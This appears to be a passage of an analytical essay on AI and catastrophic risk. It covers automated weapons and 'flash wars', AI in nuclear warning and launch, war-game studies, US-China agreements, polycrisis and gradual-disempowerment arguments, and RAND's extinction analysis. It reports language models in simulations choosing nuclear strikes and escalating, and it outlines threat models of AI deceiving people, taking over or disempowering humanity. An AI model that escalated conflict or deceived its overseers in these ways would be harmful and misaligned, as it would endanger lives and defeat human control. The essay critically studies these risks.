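Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with drones and automated defences. One side's software misclassifies a sudden turn by the other side's drone as an attack and jams the drone's signals. Jamming often comes before a strike, so the other side's software fires at the ship responsible, and the first side's software fires back. Only the first step was a mistake. Ten rounds at one second per response would be over in ten seconds, too soon for the two governments to telephone each other, whereas they would have ten hours if an officer took an hour to approve each response.

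In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash. No outside authority can pause a war the way a stock exchange can pause trading.

Competition may still push generals to automate, as it pushes companies. A commander who thinks he would almost certainly lose a war against a faster enemy may accept a 10% chance of a disastrous malfunction.

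Some automatic retaliation may already be possible. In 2014 Edward Snowden described a US National Security Agency program called MonsterMind, which would detect cyberattacks and could strike back without human involvement. He warned that attackers could disguise where an attack came from, so the program might hit an innocent country.

However, most weapons are much slower than software. Automated systems might sink a few ships within minutes, but a government needs days or weeks to move an army, and its leaders can change their minds in that time. Nuclear missiles are the main exception, because they can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour. A flash war would be most dangerous if it damaged something needed to control nuclear forces, such as a warning satellite, because leaders might then think a nuclear attack had begun.

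### Warning, advice and launch

In nuclear weapons systems, AI could help detect an attack, advise leaders on how to respond, or launch the weapons itself. Each role carries different risks.

Most alarms from an early-warning system can be false even if the system is accurate, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. An AI that cut false alarms to one day in 100,000 would raise this to one in 11, but the other ten would still be false. Alarms would come about 250 years apart, so the officer on duty would probably never have seen the system make a mistake and might be less inclined to doubt it.

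As an adviser, AI could summarise intelligence, predict the enemy's next move or rank the options. A person would still decide, but perhaps with very little time. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and leaders need ten minutes to decide and give orders, that leaves 20 minutes to check the warning. If faster weapons arrive in 12 minutes, leaders have only two minutes to check it and may have to rely on the AI's assessment.

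Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons removes the last person who could refuse. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a strike had killed the country's leaders, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Such a system gives leaders less reason to fire at the first warning, because they can be sure their country will retaliate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when automation reduces human control. But reduced human control would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

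### What Petrov's doubt was worth

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew the system was new. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles.

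Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the leadership might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very tense. If leaders had thought that the chance of an attack that day was one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, they would have expected an alarm from the imaginary warning system above to be right about half the time.

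His doubt was valuable partly because it drew on knowledge that was not in the satellite data. A program that only detected missile launches could not have taken into account how unlikely it was that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A modern language model might well point this out, but it would need to do so reliably in a situation that had never come up in its training.

American officers had a similar scare in November 1979, when their screens showed a massive Soviet attack. They checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and discovered that data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In both cases people had a few minutes and a second source of information.

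### When people were the danger

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, is said to have talked him out of it, though accounts differ. Meanwhile, top US military commanders urged President Kennedy to attack Cuba, not knowing that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

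People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

A human in the chain of command is therefore a safeguard only if that person has time to think and feels free to disagree. A frightened officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation may add little safety.

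### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models behave in simulated crises. In each game, one model ran all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The researchers ran ten games for each model in each of three scenarios, or 150 in all.

None of the models significantly reduced tensions over the course of the games, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did in every scenario. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21% of their actions, but with eight countries taking hundreds of actions between them, that still came to about one strike per game for GPT-3.5 in the peaceful starting scenario. For a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, about 7% of actions were nuclear strikes,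 and its explanation for one of them ended "We have it! Let's use it."

Those models are now very old, and the study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. In its war game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts in the same crisis.

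The models and the experts agreed in many ways, and both took account of whether China seemed to want to escalate. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine. They were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets, but also more likely to hold fire unless the other side fired first. There was no clear pattern in the second half. Payne later described the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than people, but these mixed results don't support so strong a claim.

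Payne's own study used much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

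The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear level or higher | Threat of an all-out strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of games. That figure may be too high, because it seems to include every game in which a side reached that level or a higher one, and some of the higher levels are only threats. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

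All-out war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. (Payne's main text explains that GPT-5.2 had picked lower levels, though some footnotes say it chose all-out war.) Each nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident. At 10%, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident, and its opponent can't tell that the escalation was accidental.

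Playing against other models, GPT-5.2 was cautious in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### What the games show about AI advisers

The games are weak evidence of what a government would do. Real decisions pass through many people who would suffer in a war, while a model loses nothing in a simulated one. Payne's rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated more usually gained ground, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win therefore had little reason to make concessions. The instructions also described some leaders as inclined to take risks and told some that their opportunity might never return. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models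 make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

They are better evidence about models as advisers, because an official would also describe a situation to a model and ask what to do. If a deadline in the description can turn cautious advice into aggressive advice, an official in a hurry could get a more dangerous answer without realising why. Clear instructions may not solve this. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese ships when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American lives, and the model may have given that more weight than avoiding escalation.

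Having one model simulate a debate among several people may not help either. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, simulated team members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. Newer models may be better at simulating such differences. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions or training could have made their models less likely to escalate. But an army would have to find the right instructions before a crisis, using simulations that may not resemble it.

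Rivera and colleagues warn that even if a model only gives advice, officials may come to rely on it and follow its suggestions with little thought, so that in practice the model would be making the decisions.

### Weapons and promises at the end of 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Simple versions have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and dives into them. In Ukraine, some drones use software to follow a target after jamming cuts their link to the operator, though a person has usually chosen the target. UN experts reported that drones had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020, but did not establish that any of the drones attacked without human control.

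These weapons can make mistakes quickly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American plane, killing three airmen. Neither mistake widened the war, because the victims were on the American side. Mistakenly shooting down a Chinese or Russian plane would be harder to explain and could lead to escalation.

The United States plans to rely more on such systems. In September 2026 its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Two bills introduced in June would protect human judgment and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them.

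Promises about nuclear weapons go further than those about other weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia did not join either statement. These promises still allow AI to detect an attack or advise on the response, so a president could keep all of them and still launch because an AI had made a mistake.

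The latest agreement is broader but vaguer. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). Because of the word "major", the agreement might not cover the small clashes that begin a flash war. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

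It would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that needs a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants a ban on autonomous weapons, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Compliance with a ban would be hard to check for the same reasons.

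A separate agreement from September could be more useful in an emergency. The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, starting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent suggested that the talks cover topics including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*). In November, Bessent said the channel was still being set up (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

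In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew about it. A direct channel between the two sides would let that side explain, but the other would have to believe it, and both would have to hold their fire while they talked.

### Whether AI could make war less likely

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, examines how AI might lead to war. AI could give a country enough of an advantage to tempt it to attack, or frighten a rival into attacking before it falls behind. It could make aggression cheaper, or cause so much unrest at home that leaders look for an enemy abroad. It could also cause accidents that lead to war, or give leaders bad advice.

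They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter attacks, and human oversight and diplomacy limit the damage from mistakes. The historical record largely supports this conclusion. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 did not lead to war, and Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down its airliner.

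These reasons are more convincing for deliberate attacks, which leaders may avoid for fear of retaliation, than for accidents, such as a program misreading a sensor. Human oversight can prevent such accidents, but armies may give it up to react faster. Even a small increase in risk would matter. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.5%, the chance over a century would be 39%. Raising the yearly chance to 0.6% would increase that to 45%, although in most years nobody would notice any difference.

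AI might also make crises safer by giving leaders better information. It could compare satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports in seconds, which would have exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 sooner. It might have told Kennedy's commanders about the nuclear weapons in Cuba. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that governments could use models to rehearse many more crises than human players have time for, to find ways to avoid accidental escalation. Models also don't panic, although Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev.

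Better information can also make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear powers feel safe partly because they can hide some of their weapons, especially on submarines. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has a 35% chance of finding them all. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%. The enemy might then think it could destroy them in a surprise attack, which would give their owner a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

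## How many smaller harms could add up to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually, through many harms that each seem survivable. Under this "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual picture, which she calls the "decisive hypothesis", in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity.

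Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of smaller AI harms to climate change, where one car's emissions hardly matter but everyone's emissions together do. She distinguishes an accumulative catastrophe, in which many ordinary systems each damage part of society and the damage spreads, from a decisive one, in which a single AI system does damage everywhere. Researchers who study misinformation or job losses have mostly worked apart from those who study extinction, but if she is right, the first group is studying early stages of the process that worries the second.

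### A scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with an imaginary 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms involved.

| Harm | What has happened by 2040 | How it weakens society |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI produces propaganda tailored to each person | Rational public debate becomes nearly impossible |
| Insecurity | Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens | Separate crimes grow into threats to national security |
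| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies have adopted mass surveillance too | People censor themselves and trust institutions less |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Markets become unstable, and the world splits into rival economic blocs |
| Rights infringement | AI invades people's privacy and profiles them unfairly | Inequality deepens and fewer people dare to dissent |

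The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The collapse then unfolds in roughly five steps:

1. Blackouts cut billions of people off from essential services.
2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash.
3. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order.
4. Faults in AI systems that used to be minor become serious and disrupt hospitals and communications.
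5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows how a harm that kills nobody at first could lead to many deaths later, by making people less able to cope with something else. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in this scenario is a successful attack on the power grids of three continents. That would be by far the worst cyberattack in history and would kill many people even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the earlier harms. A more convincing scenario would start with something that people survive easily today, such as a regional blackout lasting a few days, and explain why the society of 2040 could not survive it.

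Long blackouts would also shut down many of the systems behind the other harms, such as surveillance cameras and propaganda bots, but the distrust those systems had caused would remain.

### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims:

1. AI will cause several different harms.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately.
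3. The total damage will cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one.

The first claim is the easiest to support. Bales discusses seven harms: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He acknowledges that the number depends on how one counts, since disinformation on Monday and disinformation on Tuesday could count as two harms. He asks only that the divisions be natural and useful.

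If H stands for the amount of harm, the second claim says that for two harms A and B,

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered epidemic would kill 10,000 people in a country that responded promptly, and that medical disinformation would kill 500 people in a year without an epidemic. Together that makes 10,500 deaths. But if both happen in the same year, false rumours might delay the public's cooperation by ten days. If infections double every five days, four times as many people are infected by the time the response begins. If deaths rise in proportion, the epidemic kills 40,000 people and the total is 40,500, which is 30,000 more than the two harms would cause separately.

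Delays of this kind lead to deaths. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that starting American control measures against COVID-19 a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented over 30,000 deaths by early May. It is harder to show that disinformation causes such delays, because governments also hesitate for other reasons, such as the cost of closing businesses.

Seven harms make 21 possible pairs, and Bales doesn't go through them all. Instead, he describes four ways in which AI could make a society worse at dealing with problems in general:

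- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act would have less reason to.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

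This argument is better than a list of pairs of interacting harms, because a society that has become bad at solving problems will suffer more from almost every harm. Even one of the four could therefore make many other harms worse.

Bales accepts that the third claim is speculative. He describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries might gain extreme power and keep it, even if nobody planned a coup. People might hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controlled the result, or a weakened society might be easier for a power-seeking AI to take over. He adds that such a society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, and Kasirzadeh's scenario is closer to this.

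As worded, the third claim could be true even if the interactions made no difference. If a single AI-designed pathogen would be enough to end civilisation, the total damage would be catastrophic with or without disinformation. Bales notes that he could have required the interactions to make the difference between catastrophe and survival, but chose the weaker claim. Only the stronger claim would make polycrisis a separate reason for concern, but it is harder to defend.

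Bales's argument also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and widespread over the next few decades, but that no single government or company dominates the world at the outset, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. He doesn't argue that these assumptions are true, so his conclusion applies only to futures in which they hold.

He also does not claim that such a catastrophe is likely. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail, which looks for failures plausible enough to deserve attention. That is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but a catastrophe could meet this standard and still be very improbable.

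### AI as a risk factor

Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to AI that existed in 2022 or was likely to follow soon, such as systems that choose what people see on social media. They diagram how such systems could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In a pandemic, for example, misinformation might persuade people to refuse vaccines.

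On this account, the smaller harms don't have to add up to a collapse, because a virus or a nuclear war does the final damage. The account is therefore easier to defend than the accumulative hypothesis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also think hacking matters mainly because it raises tension between countries, whereas in the 2040 scenario it brings down the power grids directly.

Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses the word "decay" for scenarios in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without a takeover or one destructive war. Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, where a severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe. Here are four of them:

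| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | Companies rush out cheap, unreliable AI, and its mistakes affect everything from medicine to welfare payments | 7 | 2 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | One AI company becomes too powerful for governments to regulate | 6 | 3 |
| Cascading Collapse | A computer virus spreads through a heavily automated world economy | 4 | 4 |
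| Heaven on Earth | People become addicted to virtual companions and AI-made entertainment | 3 | 4 |

Martin says the scores are intuitive guesses, so the reasoning behind them is more useful than the exact numbers. In Cascading Collapse, millions of people might die, but Martin considers extinction very unlikely because people could override some systems by hand, use backups and eventually rebuild. The report concludes that most decay scenarios have no clear path to existential catastrophe, though they could make other disasters more likely. The main exception is the spread of AI-enabled weapons.

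Martin's conclusion therefore supports viewing AI as a risk factor much more than it supports the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh thinks diffuse harms could make a collapse permanent, while Martin doubts they could do so without weapons or some other disaster.

### Losing control without a collapse

In two related accounts, people lose control of society while the economy keeps growing. One is the "production web", which AI researcher Andrew Critch described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In this story, companies buy software that helps their managers and later replaces them. Fully automated companies work faster, so their competitors automate too. The automated companies trade with one another and eventually need nothing from companies run by people.

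At first people become richer. By the time they realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

Critch calls this kind of structural risk a robust agent-agnostic process, because the outcome depends little on who plays which part. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell published a classification of large-scale AI risks by who is responsible for them. They put the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where many people help build the technology and none of them is clearly accountable for the harm. This category is broader than a polycrisis, because it doesn't require the harm to be gradual or to involve several different harms.

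*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over politics and culture as well as the economy. Ordinary companies and governments might stop needing workers, customers and taxpayers, just as a dictator with advanced AI might no longer need other people. They would then have less reason to look after people, even if nobody wished them harm. Each loss would also make the others harder to resist. For instance, people without wages would have less money for political campaigns, and a government less responsive to them might do little to protect their incomes.

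In this account, people could permanently lose their influence without a cyberattack or other trigger, and unlike a coup, nobody has to plan it. Life might stay comfortable for years. The account differs from the production web mainly in its ending, because companies don't have to destroy what people need to survive.

### How well the arguments hold up

Harms can also offset one another. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, as Bales points out, and surveillance might catch someone making a pathogen. AI could also make governments more capable. Bales sets these possibilities aside because he wants to understand how things could go very wrong, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explicitly don't assess whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. These choices are reasonable when describing a danger, but they leave open whether AI is making society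 more fragile on balance.

Societies also repair damage, so harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can recover from them. Nobody has measured the real rates, but suppose a society starts with 100 points of capacity to cope, loses 10 in each crisis and regains 5 a year. If a crisis comes every three years, the society recovers fully before the next one. If a crisis comes every year, the society loses 5 points a year overall and has none left after 20 years.

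Gradual problems give people time to react. Martin warns against "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to assume that people will carry on as before while a problem gets worse. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible. Climate change is a less encouraging example, since emissions kept rising for decades after scientists warned about them.

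In reply, Kasirzadeh and Bales make the good point that these harms could weaken the institutions people would use to adapt. If the imaginary society's recovery slowed from 5 points a year to 3, even a crisis every three years would cause lasting damage, because the society would regain only 9 of every 10 points it lost. That is a reason to measure how fast institutions recover, but neither paper does so.

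It is also unclear what would make the final state permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which turned from a local outbreak into a global emergency. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19. Kulveit and colleagues explain permanence better, because in their account people lose the money and political influence they would need to regain control.

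Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the production web. He argued that a fully automated company could trade and produce as efficiently as any other while still doing what its shareholders wanted. He asked when a company whose AI really served its shareholders would start using its resources against their interests. Critch answered that companies devoted only to gaining influence would cooperate easily because they would want the same thing, and that other companies would then copy or invest in them to keep up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later made a similar objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

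Christiano's objection is convincing for people who own shares, since they could tell their AI to protect the water supply. It is less convincing for people who own nothing, because no company would have to act on their behalf. Most people could therefore lose their influence even if every AI obeyed its owner, though it is harder to explain how humanity would go extinct this way.

Almost any bad news can seem to confirm these theories. If governments grow stronger, that could be a step towards dictatorship, and if they grow weaker, a step towards collapse. Bales includes both and explains that they could occur in different countries or one after the other. Kasirzadeh's graph of growing fragility has no dates and includes temporary recoveries, so even ten good years would be compatible with it.

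Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She replies that the world is complex, and that researchers should develop simulations and ways to monitor the damage. This is a reasonable research plan, but until someone carries it out, the hypothesis makes few testable predictions. She also says there is no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis, which may be true but isn't evidence for either one.

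### What would count as evidence

One way to test the accumulative hypothesis could be to measure whether societies are taking longer to recover from similar shocks. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, whose work Kasirzadeh cites, described how lakes, climates and other systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If blackouts of the same size took longer to repair each decade, and hospitals and banks also recovered more slowly from disruptions, the hypothesis would look more likely. Steady or faster recovery would count against it. The shocks would have to be comparable, since a failed power line and a faulty software update need very different repairs.

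Researchers could also test directly whether two harms make each other worse. Suppose they compare death rates in four groups of similar regions:

| | Little disinformation | Much disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| No epidemic | 10 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 |
| Epidemic | 50 per 100,000 | 90 per 100,000 |

In these made-up figures, disinformation alone raises deaths from 10 to 12 per 100,000, and the epidemic alone raises them from 10 to 50. If the effects added up, regions with both would have 52 deaths per 100,000. They have 90, so the interaction accounts for the other 38. A result of 52 or less would count against this part of the polycrisis model. Real data would be harder to interpret, because regions where disinformation spreads easily may already have had worse hospitals or less trusted governments.

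The most useful evidence about gradual disempowerment would be how governments behave as they depend less on workers. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough preview, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people's wages. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the theory, but Norway has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so it may matter which came first. The theory would look weaker if AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes and its government still did what voters wanted.

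Kasirzadeh suggests that the bodies overseeing different sectors should share data about AI's effects, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This data would make the first two tests much easier, but she does not say how much disruption should count as dangerous.

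## Whether such a catastrophe would be existential

Both arguments conclude that the harm could be existential, not just enormous. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves rejects defining an existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. One problem is that humanity will inevitably die out one day. The definition also leaves out permanent collapse and permanent tyranny.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

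*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, examines how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scenario ending only in the collapse of society would not count.

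The world has just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. (A nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years.) Even attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. But a much milder winter than the one that followed that impact could still ruin most harvests.

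Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are less confident, and treat famine after a nuclear winter as a possible route to extinction. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that such a famine could kill more than five billion people after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, leaving about three billion alive. Researchers disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to cause a long winter.

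The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses records of past wars to estimate how likely extinction is. It fits curves to the share of humanity killed in each year's conflicts and extends them to 100%. The curves that best fit the deadliest years imply that extinction is astronomically unlikely. Some others give estimates as high as 5%, which the post rejects as far too high. Nearly all of those wars involved no nuclear weapons, so the records are a poor guide to a nuclear war.

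The RAND team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill 99.99995% of humanity.

Most survivors would probably be people who never caught the disease. If it reached 99% of the world and killed 99.99% of those it infected, about 800,000 people would recover, but 80 million would never have been ill. The number of survivors would therefore depend much more on how many people avoided infection than on how many recovered. Vermeer and his colleagues judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. They thought the main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves. In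 1918, a strict quarantine kept influenza out of American Samoa, which had no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. The team could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but did not rule them out.

The RAND team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this "a true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

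Making so much gas in secret would be hard. In 2018 scientists noticed that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-damaging chemical. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell. An attacker trying to heat the planet would need to release over 10,000 times as much.

An attacker could also combine methods. The Sociable quotes the team's example of a pathogen that kills fewer than 99% of people, followed by nuclear strikes where survivors live. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible. This does not prove their hypothesis, because they examined only three methods and did not rule out two of them.

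### Human attackers and accidental failures

The team listed four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction. The last column below applies their list to people.

| Requirement | An AI | A group of people |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | It would have to acquire this aim somehow | A few people may already have it |
| Control of key physical systems | It needs robots, hacked machines or human helpers | They have hands, but need laboratories, factories or weapons |
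| The ability to win people's help and avoid detection | It has to deceive people for long enough to finish | They have the same problem, and members may talk |
| The ability to carry on as society collapses | It needs electricity and repairs after the people who provide them have died | They have to survive their own attack and still travel the world looking for survivors |

People would find it easier than an AI would to start an attack meant to cause human extinction, but probably no easier to complete it. To succeed, they would also have to die themselves. If a cult vaccinated several thousand members against its own plague, those members might be enough to repopulate the world, in which case humanity would survive. But if it vaccinated nobody, the plague would leave few members to hunt for other survivors.

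A human group with AI agents might do better than either alone, because the people could supply the aim and the agents the skill. But someone would still have to keep the agents' computers running. Trials of whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory provide evidence about an early stage of such an attack, but little evidence about whether anyone could reach every island and research station on Earth.

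Vermeer and his colleagues also concluded that extinction in any of their scenarios "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking" it, as quoted in The Sociable. This is a serious problem for the claim that linked systems could cause extinction, because a cascade involves no such intent. Even if a false alarm started a nuclear war, the team's analysis suggests that some people would survive.

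However, their conclusion covers only the three methods they studied, and none of them resembles the "production web", in which automated companies gradually use up what people need to live.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophic AI risk doesn't require any intention to harm people. They point to organisational failure and competition to deploy AI, as well as harmful use and AI systems with the wrong goals. Their argument may be compatible with RAND's, because they count irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human power alongside extinction. It could easily be true that, of these three outcomes, only extinction requires intent.

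### Losing control before dying out

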